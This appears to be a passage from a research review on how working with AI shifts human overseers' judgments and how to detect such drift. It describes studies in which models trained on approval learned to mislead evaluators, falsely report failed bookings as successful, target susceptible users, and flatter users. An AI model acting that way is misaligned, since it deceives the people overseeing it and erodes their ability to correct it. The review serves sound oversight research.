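Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran experiments with 1,401 participants in total. In the first, 50 people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, with half a second per array, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the arrays were more sad, but the participants chose "more sad" for 53%.

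The researchers trained a neural network on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays, half of them again sad. It classified 65% as "more sad". It probably exaggerated the error because people's answers were inconsistent. When a network can't predict individual answers well, it can still improve its score by choosing the more common answer more often. Glickman and Sharot tested this explanation by training the network on correct labels with 3% of them switched to "more sad", and it reproduced the 3-point bias. When they trained it on random labels with the same bias, the only pattern to learn was that "more sad" was more common, and the network gave that answer every time. Careless verdicts from the charity's reviewers could therefore do more damage than their average error suggests.

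Another 50 people then judged 150 arrays alone and called 49.9% of them more sad. They judged 300 more with the network. For each array, they gave an answer, saw the network's and could then change their own. They did so on about a third of the arrays where the two disagreed. Their first answers also shifted toward the network's, even though they gave these before seeing its answer to the same array. The share of first answers that were "more sad" rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last, and averaged 56.3% overall. By the last block, the participants had moved about three quarters of the way from their rate when judging alone to the network's rate.

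Another group went through the same procedure but saw other people's answers instead of the network's, and their rate hardly moved, from 50.6% to 51.5%. This was partly because the human partners were less biased, choosing "more sad" for about 55% of arrays. Glickman and Sharot therefore repeated the experiment with false labels. In the last block, the rate reached 55.3% among people who saw the network's answers but believed they came from a person, and 54.6% among people who saw human answers but believed they came from an AI. Both the bias in the answers and the belief that an AI gave them seem to shift people's judgments, so a reviewer may pick up an error from the system that she would not pick up from a colleague.

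The participants seem to have recalibrated, needing less sadness before they answered "more sad", but a percentage of answers isn't enough to rule out that they also began to look at different features of the faces.

As in the charity's procedure, people judged case after case alongside a system trained on human verdicts. But a half-second glimpse leaves people unsure and gives them nothing to check, whereas the charity's reviewers can open the study. Glickman and Sharot also describe a snowball effect, in which small errors grow into much larger ones. However, they never retrained the network on the second group's answers, so they observed only one cycle of the loop, and any further growth is an extrapolation.

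### When the algorithm is right

In the second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling from left to right. They did 30 trials with each of three algorithms. One was always correct, one overestimated by about 25 points, and one made errors of the same average size in no consistent direction. Participants again gave their own estimate first.

Participants overestimated by an average of 0.6 points before working with any algorithm and by 2.7 points with the biased one. The increase is about 8% of the algorithm's bias. In a follow-up, 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks and overestimated by an average of 5 points, about a fifth of the algorithm's bias. With the accurate algorithm, participants' average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5, and in a similar follow-up it fell by 3.6 points.

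These results support the second view as well as the third. People absorbed whatever regularity the algorithm had, so whether they learned or drifted depended on the algorithm. The drift was a fairly uniform shift along the scale, which is recalibration. The improvement may not have involved any change of standard, since people who see the correct answer after every attempt can get better at estimating without one.

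The participants also said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the influence was equal by two measures. If the charity asked its reviewers whether the system had changed their standard, the reviewers would probably underestimate its effect most when the system was biased. The task differs greatly from expert oversight, though, because people don't have professional views about moving dots, and the participants had no reason to suspect the algorithm and no power to correct it.

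### Who looks like a financial manager

Glickman and Sharot also tested a real system, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When they asked it for photographs of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. In the United States, about 44% of financial managers are men of any race.

They then ran an experiment with 100 participants. On each trial, participants saw six faces, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the person most likely to be a financial manager. They did this 100 times, looked at the generated pictures in sets of three for a second and a half each, and then repeated the task. They chose white men on 32.4% of trials before seeing the pictures and 38.2% after. A control group that looked at pictures of fractals instead went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

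This experiment comes closer to redefinition than the ones with faces or dots, because being white and male came to count for more. But participants had been given a definition of the job and were asked about likelihood. Someone who took the pictures as evidence about real managers could have changed their answers because of bad evidence while keeping the same concept. Participants were also not asked to check the pictures, so the experiment resembles scrolling past AI images online more than it resembles oversight.

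Glickman and Sharot did not test whether any of these effects last.

### Scientists who rated the same idea twice

A study at Duke University comes much closer to expert oversight. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 active researchers from six departments rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one idea from a published paper close to the researcher's field. The published idea was the same in both rounds, but it was formatted like the others and the researchers did not know it would return. The researchers gave each idea an overall score from 0 to 10 and rated it on eight criteria, including originality and clarity.

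The unchanged idea scored an average of 0.44 points higher in the second round (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 1.01), a shift that is not statistically significant. It becomes significant under some ways of excluding outliers, but not in the main analysis, which includes everyone, so the paper's title overstates the average result.

The study is more convincing about how inconsistent individual scientists are. The reliability of the overall score was about 0.59, where 1 would mean that every scientist gave the idea the same score twice. By the paper's calculation, a single scientist's score would have to change by about 4.4 points to be confidently distinguished from noise. For ratings of clarity, agreement between the two rounds was only 0.28 on a similar scale. With this much noise, a study would need about 200 scientists to have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.44. A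 charity with a dozen reviewers who each rejudged one summary would be unlikely to detect a shift of that size.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how much each criterion contributed to the overall score and found no significant change in any of the eight weights. If the average rise is real, it looks like recalibration, with the same priorities and slightly more generous marks. This finding is fairly good evidence against a large redefinition over a few weeks, but weaker evidence against a small one, which a study of this size could easily miss.

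Nobody knows what caused the rise, if there was one. The order of the ideas didn't explain it, nor did the quality of the preceding ideas, the time of day or the number of days between rounds. Zhang and colleagues also had 24 other researchers rate the same seven ideas in both rounds, to see whether familiarity with the survey raises scores. Scores rose by only 0.13, but the interval of −0.24 to 0.51 is too wide to rule out an effect as large as 0.44.

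Contrast could also explain the rise. The scientists rated the published ideas well above the AI-generated ones, and a sound idea may look better to someone who has read a dozen weak ones. But every scientist in the study read AI-generated ideas, so the study has no comparison group that could link the rise to AI. It therefore can't show that any overseer concept drift took place.

### A gain that may have come from the raters

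Zhang and colleagues' AI system generated a pool of 100 ideas for each participant, and a language model scored them and picked six. After the first round of human ratings, the researchers adjusted the model's scoring to match those ratings, and the model picked six ideas from the same pool for the second round.

The second set scored 0.29 points higher than the first, but the score for the unchanged idea rose by more than that. When the researchers subtracted each scientist's change on the unchanged idea, the difference between the sets became −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. In an ordinary evaluation, the developers would have reported the 0.29-point rise as an improvement.

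The paper concludes that the apparent gain disappeared after correction for drift. But the corrected interval still includes the original 0.29, so a safer conclusion is that the study doesn't show whether tuning helped. The correction also adds noise, because it relies on two scores that one person gave to one idea. On average, nearly three of the six AI ideas appeared in both rounds, which left less room for improvement. Among ideas that appeared in only one round, the raw gain was 0.57 and the corrected gain was 0.12, which is not significant either.

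The correction also assumes that scientists who become more generous towards a published human idea become equally generous towards AI-generated ones. If they rated the published idea higher because the competing ideas were weak, this assumption fails and the correction subtracts too much. An unchanged AI-generated idea would have been a better comparison.

Even so, this study most resembles a correction loop of those covered here. Experts judged AI output in their own field, and their judgments changed what the system showed them next. The main difference is that the scientists saw only ideas, without the system's verdicts or arguments for them, and spent less than about an hour on the two surveys. The charity's reviewers read the system's argument for its verdict every time, so they are under much more pressure to change their judgments.

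### Trainees after the AI has gone

*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) reviews several medical studies of what people do once they no longer have an AI's help. In one, by Vicente and colleagues, medical trainees received advice from an AI with a systematic bias. They repeated the bias when they later made decisions alone, but they also did slightly better on cases like those the AI had got right.

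In another study by Cabitza and Vicente, trainees' later accuracy depended on how the AI support had worked, especially on whether they received feedback after each case. Cabitza and Vicente interpreted the higher accuracy as a sign that knowledge had transferred, but Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues point out that the trainees might only have changed how readily they gave a particular answer.

It is easy to confuse the two. Suppose one of the charity's reviewers judges 50 supported summaries and 50 unsupported ones, before and after some months with the system:

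| | Unsupported summaries rejected | Supported summaries rejected | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 5 | 75 |
| After | 40 | 15 | 75 |

She now rejects 10 more summaries of each kind, supported and unsupported, and is right no more often than before. But if the charity tests her only on unsupported summaries, her accuracy has risen from 60% to 80%, and she appears to have learned a lot. Recalibration would produce this pattern. The medical results could reflect recalibration, redefinition or real learning, and measuring accuracy on one kind of case won't show which. Trainees are a better stand-in for expert overseers than members of the public are, but they were there to learn from advice, whereas overseers are supposed to correct it.

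Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues also cite a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, which found that doctors who had routinely used AI detected fewer adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) without it than they had before. Unlike most of these studies, it looked at professionals in their daily work. However, the evidence is observational. The decline could reflect lost practice or attention, and it is not on its face recalibration or redefinition, since a doctor who misses a growth may still have the same idea of what an adenoma is. A similar decline would still matter to the charity, because reviewers who have stopped noticing missing control groups will agree with a system that ignores them.

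### Values that shift for one task

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) examined whether such shifts last. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing three real dilemmas, with AI playing a part only in the second. For that dilemma, some participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the chatbots to support the participants' reasoning without recommending anything or promoting any values. The other participants read a fixed text that combined considerations from the same three models. After each dilemma, everyone filled in a standard questionnaire about their values.

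Compared with the readers, people who had talked to a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to values that concern other people. The difference was between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the chatbot, but had shrunk to almost nothing by the third dilemma.

The participants changed how much weight they gave each value without becoming stricter or more lenient, which is closer to redefinition than to recalibration. The result shows that a system can alter people's priorities without arguing for a conclusion. But the participants were members of the public advising strangers, and the effect did not last into the next task. If experts respond in the same way, a reviewer might weigh values differently while she can see the system's justification and return to her own priorities soon afterwards.

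### Words that people pick up

The effect on vocabulary seems to last longer. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot, which secretly used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". The participants then spent three minutes on unrelated puzzles before describing new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's choice of words.

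The same researchers looked for this effect in 824,634 unscripted podcast episodes. They compared the use of words that ChatGPT uses unusually often with an estimate of how common those words would have been without ChatGPT, based on other words with similar histories. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% above this estimate between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release. It later fell to 15% below, after the word had become notorious as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI's newer models had stopped overusing it. Less notorious words such as "meticulous" and "boast" stayed above their estimates.

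These findings show people adopting new wording, which is neither recalibration nor redefinition. A person who says "mug" instead of "cup" still sorts crockery the same way, and the podcasters were not acting as overseers. The implication for correction loops is more modest. Reviewers who adopt the system's phrases will sound as if they share its concepts, both in written comments and in conversation, whether or not they do. The decline of "delve" also suggests that people can reverse an influence they have noticed, but almost nobody in the experiment noticed being influenced.

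### Persuasion and how much of it survives

AI used to persuade people can have larger effects. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, who had prepared in advance and could win cash prizes, raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with a chat on a neutral topic. AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

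The AI's advantage appears to come from the number of claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Accuracy mattered less, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). This is worrying for reviewers who rely on long justifications, although a reviewer with the study open can check more than these participants probably did.

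In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again, between 5 and 10 months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. In the fourth experiment, AI had been much better than professional fundraisers at getting people to give part of a £1 bonus to charity. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

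Most of the persuasive effect wears off, but a little lasts a long time. Shifts in moral judgment may follow a similar pattern over shorter periods. Rahman and colleagues report that, in a study by Teng and colleagues, five minutes with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgments shifted those judgments for two weeks.

These experiments measure changes of opinion, which are different from recalibration and redefinition. Someone can be persuaded to support a housing policy without changing their idea of what makes a policy good. The participants were also members of the public, and the researchers had told the AI to persuade them, whereas nobody has told the charity's system to persuade anyone.

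The decay in the system's influence protects a reviewer's own standard better than it protects the training data. Reviewers record their verdicts right after reading the system's justification, when its influence is strongest, and developers train on those verdicts. Even if a reviewer returns to her own standard by the weekend, the labels she gave that week still reflect the system's.

Reviewers also use the same system repeatedly. Hackenburg and colleagues say future work should test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) offers a hint that they might. It found that repeated conversations with an AI designed to seek a relationship with users changed their beliefs about whether AI systems are conscious, but a single conversation had no significant effect. Those users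 may have changed their concept of consciousness or only their opinion of the AI, and companionship is very different from checking medical summaries. But if reviewers' standards respond to repetition as these beliefs did, single-session experiments will underestimate how far daily users' standards shift.

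## Whether systems trained on approval win it without earning it

Exposure to AI output can shift people's judgments even when the AI gains nothing by it. People who hold the fourth view also claim that a system trained on approval will learn to get it by means other than doing the task well. Testing this requires training a system on approval and then checking its work against a standard the approvers don't control. Two teams published the first direct tests in 2024, one with human evaluators and one with simulated users.

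### More approval, same accuracy

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method for training chatbots, on two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether an output came from before or after the training.

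During training, Wen and colleagues used stand-ins for these evaluators to set the reward. For the questions, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgments of similar arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

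| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

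The models' correctness hardly rose in any of the three settings. In the first, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

By a rough calculation, practically all the extra approval went to programs that didn't work. Assuming the share of correct outputs stayed the same, the rise in approval is the number of extra wrong outputs approved minus the number of extra correct ones rejected, and the rise in evaluators' errors is the sum of the two. For the programs, both rises are about 14 points, so the evaluators approved about 14 more wrong programs in every 100 they judged and were no more likely to reject correct ones.

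Carelessness doesn't explain this, since the evaluators used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. After training, wrong answers came with more convincing evidence, some of it invented or picked selectively from the story, and the arguments contained fewer contradictions. Wrong programs were harder to read but more often passed the few tests that evaluators wrote.

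Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the choice of reward caused the difference, but the remedy is little use to the charity, which wouldn't need reviewers if it already knew which summaries were well-supported.

Wen and colleagues had less success with a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code on cue, but it did little better than chance on their models. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports better results on sycophancy from training a model to answer questions about its own behaviour, but does not test Wen and colleagues' models.

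### The missing stories

Much of the question-answering result may come from faults in the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) found that the code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to about 480 during training. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the questions. The reward models saw no story at all. Training could therefore reward little except plausible-sounding arguments. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models chose the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

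They then supplied the full stories to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering. Training on general chatbot preferences now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. This counts in favour of the first view, because a reward model fitted to people's preferences made the system much more accurate once both models had the evidence.

The critique doesn't establish what caused the original reward hacking. Its summary attributes the problem entirely to the missing text. But when Chandna and colleagues cut the text again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance and the reward hacking didn't return, so the newer model or the added reasoning may have removed it. They also counted something as reward hacking only if accuracy fell while reward rose. That definition excludes a model that earns more reward while its accuracy stays at chance,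 which is close to what Wen and colleagues had complained about.

Chandna and colleagues re-ran only one of the three settings, and without human evaluators. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. In another version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect in that task.

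That version also includes a reply from Wen's team. They say that popular training software often cuts texts short, and that many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. This reason has some merit, since a reviewer with many summaries to check may not open the studies. But the team's own evaluators had the story for three minutes, so the reward model had less access to it than the people it stood in for. And hiding most of the story from the system being trained doesn't imitate any limit on its overseers. The programming result is therefore stronger. The question-answering result mostly shows what can happen when neither the system nor its judge can see the evidence.

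### Users who are easy to please

Carroll, one of the critics, doesn't doubt the general danger. He also co-wrote *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), the second of the 2024 tests, which trained chatbots on users' ratings instead of evaluators' judgments. Language models simulated the users and rated the replies. In each round, the researchers adjusted a small chatbot towards replies that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down, then generated new conversations with the adjusted version.

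The researchers tested the chatbot in four situations. Some users wanted encouragement in a harmful habit, and some were undecided about a risky act. Others asked political questions, or asked the chatbot to book something with a tool that failed without their seeing it. The chatbot had already had safety training and at first behaved well in most of them. Within a few rounds of further training, it was encouraging the harmful habits, reporting failed bookings as successful and agreeing with extreme political opinions. The researchers saw similar changes in another family of models, including one about three times as large.

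In a further experiment on harmful habits, most users rewarded good advice and only a few rewarded encouragement of the habit. The chatbot received a short description of each user that hinted at their character. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, it learned to encourage the habit in them and to advise everyone else properly. If one in 50 of the charity's reviewers approves anything that sounds confident, and the system can detect when she is on duty, it could leave out caveats only for her, and the other 49 would see nothing wrong. A random check of 100 verdicts would include none of hers about 13% of the time.

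Williams and colleagues point out that paid annotators are harder to target because a model usually has no information about who will judge its output. The model can still learn tactics that win annotators' approval on average.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding standard safety data did little to help, even when it made up to 75% of the training data, though it improved the models' scores on safety tests. Having another model remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but no version of the filter was clearly best. In the booking task, the filter stopped the false reports of success, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking. Even the most harmful models often scored about the same on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity as before training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores didn't change at all.

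No real people took part in the experiment, so it doesn't measure how many users reward bad advice. It shows what training does if some users do and the chatbot can recognise them from what they write. For a product with hundreds of millions of users, it is fairly plausible that 2% fit this description.

### An update that tested well

In April 2025, OpenAI unintentionally ran something similar on real users. It released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it a few days later because it was too sycophantic.

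OpenAI's first account of what happened, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes an update that combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

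Before the launch, the usual tests, including those of behaviour, generally looked good, and people in a small user trial seemed to like the new version. But OpenAI includes thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its measures in user trials, and it had also trained the updated model on such ratings. A model that had learned to win thumbs-up without being more useful would probably do well in that trial.

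A few of OpenAI's expert testers said before launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and others were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, although people at OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time. OpenAI had no pre-launch test that measured sycophancy. The company weighed the testers' impressions against good numbers, went with the numbers, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

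The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage, user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users' reactions helped reveal a fault that their ratings had probably helped cause. OpenAI corrected the problem quickly once people noticed it, but a smaller increase in flattery might not have stood out.

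The episode is weaker evidence about causes. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, and the company had changed several things at once. Neither account reports a test of whether removing only the new reward signal would end the sycophancy.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when user trials look good. It also said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight. This second change should help against flattery that people soon tire of, but it has the same drawbacks as any longer time horizon.

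### Advice that takes the user's side

A milder form of sycophancy was common in other companies' models too. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 models endorsed something a user had done or planned to do. It used 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the poster was in the wrong, and 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as lying to a colleague or forging a signature.

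The models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of the Reddit cases and the harmful acts in 47%. On the general requests, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The study's headline figure, that AI affirms users 49% more often than people do, is an average over the general requests and the Reddit posts (Stanford University, 2026). It must be a difference in percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts is 0% and a relative increase can't be calculated from zero. On this reading, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the general requests.

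These rates leave out replies that took no clear side. For the harmful statements, a typical model took a side about 1,430 times. If it answered all 6,560, it endorsed roughly a tenth of them, which is still a lot but much lower than the 47% among replies that took a side. The study also doesn't show why the models behave this way, and since a preprint appeared in October 2025, it doesn't cover models released after that.

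Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where most people thought they were in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 participants talked with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. The chatbot was sycophantic for some participants and not for others.

Among the people who discussed their own conflicts, those with the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts, where ratings of being in the right were 43% and 62% higher and willingness to repair was 21% and 28% lower. Neither the tone of the reply, warm or neutral, nor whether participants believed it came from a person or an AI significantly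 affected either outcome. Telling people that their adviser is a machine is therefore unlikely to protect them from these effects.

The experiments compare sycophantic replies with candid ones, so some of the gap may come from candid replies making people doubt themselves. They also measure people's intentions immediately after one exchange, not whether they later apologised. In an exploratory analysis, the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their perspective. This omission may partly explain the replies' effect, and it resembles a justification that leaves out a study's caveats.

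Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and said they were more likely to use it again.

### From a preference to a reward

Developers train models on ratings much like these participants', though nobody trained a model on these particular ratings. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about conflicts in which they are in the wrong. They give a thumbs-up to 70% of the replies that take their side and 50% of those that don't. A version that takes their side half the time gets 600 thumbs-up, and a version that does so 80% of the time gets 660. Training on the ratings favours the second version, and so does a user trial. The people on the other side of those conflicts, who weren't in the conversations, might have rated the replies very differently.

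A 2024 Anthropic paper, quoted in Fortune (2026), concluded that sycophancy is "likely driven in part by human preference judgments favoring sycophantic responses." The other likely source is imitation of agreeable human writing, and Williams and colleagues say it remains somewhat unclear how much each contributes.

Cheng and colleagues worry that developers have little reason to reduce a behaviour that users like. The GPT-4o episode suggests they have some reason, at least when the flattery is blatant. It is less clear why a company would remove a mild bias towards the user's side that raises its ratings by a few points.

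Drift could strengthen the reward further, as with reviewers who come to expect confident justifications. People who are often told they are right may rate the next candid reply lower. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general version of this, in which models and their evaluators adapt to each other until they share the same blind spots. For now this is a hypothesis. Cheng and colleagues measured the effect of one reading or one conversation, and didn't check whether it changed how people rated later advice.

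### Changing the person who rates

A system could go further and change its overseers because doing so earns their approval later, as in the example of Bob and the conspiracy theories. Wen and colleagues' experiment couldn't have shown this, because each evaluator saw a question only once and nobody checked whether the evaluators' standards had changed by the end.

The closest thing to a demonstration comes from Williams and colleagues' simulation of users who were undecided about a risky act. Users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to play down the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Training therefore taught the system to change users' behaviour in a way that raised its later ratings. But the researchers had written the good experience into the simulation, and they call this part of the set-up unrealistic.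 Another limitation is that the chatbot changed the users' circumstances rather than their idea of what good advice is.

If influence pays off later, longer conversations should produce more of it. Williams and colleagues trained over as many as ten steps and found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the training was unstable and they concluded that their method did not work well enough over longer horizons.

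They also had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. The chatbot nearly always justified the harmful encouragement as good for the user, and quite often expressed a willingness to mislead users for their own benefit. This reasoning looks strategic, but a model's written reasoning may not reflect what actually produces its answer, and Williams and colleagues suggest that training had distorted it to fit whatever earned a reward. Approval can count as manipulated whether or not the model acts strategically.

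There is very little long-term evidence from real users. Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, call for independent studies that follow people over time and include effects on their judgment. They describe developers' efforts as uneven and only partly transparent. The longest experiment they discuss followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who spent more time with a chatbot were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. But participants chose how much time to spend, so loneliness may have led them to use the chatbot more, and these outcomes don't measure whether anyone's concepts changed.

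A direct test would need real reviewers and at least a few months. Researchers could train one system only on each week's approval and another on approval over the whole period, then compare how far each system's reviewers had moved from their original standard. If the second system's reviewers had moved further, and in the direction that made approval easier to win, that would be good evidence that the system had changed their standard because doing so increased its approval.

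## How drift and manipulated agreement could be detected

Any such test needs a way to measure how far reviewers' standards have moved, and so does a charity that only wants to know whether its own system has improved. Agreement alone can't measure this, but other checks can. Several of these depend on judgments reviewers record before they first use the system, so the charity has to plan ahead.

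### Old cases judged again

An *anchor item* is an unchanged case that overseers judge again at intervals. If reviewers rejected a summary in January but approve the same summary, with the same justification, in June, their judgment must have changed.

With yes-or-no verdicts, the direction of the changes matters more than their number. Suppose reviewers change their verdicts on 12 of 100 anchors. If six go each way, the cause is probably ordinary inconsistency. If 11 of the 12 go from rejection to approval, the reviewers have almost certainly become more lenient, because chance would produce such an uneven split less than 1% of the time.

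Rescoring a single anchor can reliably detect only large shifts in one person's standard. In the Duke study, which used a published research idea as its anchor, Zhang and colleagues estimated the measurement error of one score at 1.585 points on a 10-point scale. Both scores carry this error, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × 1.585 = 2.24 points even if the person's standard stays the same. About 95% of such chance differences are smaller than 1.96 × 2.24 = 4.4 points, so only a larger change in one scientist's score is clear evidence of a shift.

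Averaging over many people reduces the noise. For an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.5 points, a study needs about ((1.96 + 0.84) × 2.24 / 0.5)² = 157 raters if each of them judges one anchor twice. The charity has nowhere near that many reviewers, but it can give each of them more anchors:

| Anchors per reviewer | Smallest detectable shift in one reviewer | Reviewers needed to detect an average shift of 0.5 |
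|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 points | 157 |
| 4 | 2.2 points | 39 |
| 10 | 1.4 points | 16 |
| 20 | 1.0 points | 8 |

These figures assume that errors on different anchors are independent and that all reviewers shift by about the same amount. If some become stricter and others more lenient, the charity will need more reviewers. Anchors also take time, and Zhang and colleagues used only one per person because their survey already took 20 to 30 minutes. If a careful check of a summary takes 15 minutes, each reviewer will spend five hours per round on 20 anchors.

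Reviewers may also remember an anchor and repeat their old verdict, which would hide a change in their judgment. Sports researchers usually wait one or two weeks before they code a match again. In *Assessing the inter- & intra-reliability of a customised volleyball performance analysis system*, after each of nine four-week blocks, the main coder re-coded one match from the block that had just ended, for a total of 6,906 ball contacts. The study therefore compared the coder's judgment only with that of a few weeks earlier. A coder who drifted slightly every month could pass all nine checks and still end up far from the original standard. The charity should keep its January anchors and compare every later verdict on them with the January verdict.

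Anchors don't show why a standard moved or whether the change was an improvement. They also don't detect manipulation that doesn't change the standard. For example, a justification that omits a caveat can mislead the same reviewer in both January and June, even if the reviewer's standard stays the same.

### Whether recertification holds raters steady

Some organisations also retest their raters against an answer key, partly to stop them from drifting. Barwick, Urajnik and Moore (2012), in *Training and Maintaining System-Wide Reliability in Outcome Management*, studied this in Ontario, where children's mental health services must use a scale that rates how badly a child is doing in eight areas, such as school and mood. To become certified, practitioners take a two-day workshop and score ten written cases. The scale's author and a psychiatrist agreed on the scores in the answer key. Barwick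 and colleagues followed 315 practitioners trained by an outside team and asked them to score ten more cases after one year and again after three.

Their scores stayed close to the key. The average correlation for each area ranged from 0.91 to 0.99 at the start and from 0.92 to 0.99 after three years. It fell slightly for thinking problems, from 0.983 to 0.962, and rose for school, from 0.956 to 0.982. The study suggests that people with detailed written rules and occasional retests can apply the same standard for years.

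However, only 193 of the 315 remained after three years, and those who dropped out may have drifted more. A second group, trained by colleagues, shrank from 140 to 32. The 315 may also have been unusually diligent, since all of them completed the one-year retest, compared with 61% of certified practitioners outside the study. Written cases are also easier to score consistently. Barwick and colleagues cite earlier work that found a reliability of 0.90 for written cases and 0.66 for real ones.

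Correlation also cannot detect a uniform change in strictness. If the key gives three children 0, 10 and 20, and a practitioner gives them 10, 20 and 30, the correlation is a perfect 1 although every score is too high. The charity should therefore record how far its reviewers' scores are above or below the key on average. The system's justifications may also pull the charity's reviewers towards another standard, whereas nothing in the practitioners' daily work did so.

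### Judges from outside

An *unexposed panel* is a group of qualified judges who have not worked with the system whose outputs they assess. If the charity's reviewers approve far more of the system's outputs than the panel does, working with the system may have changed the reviewers' standard.

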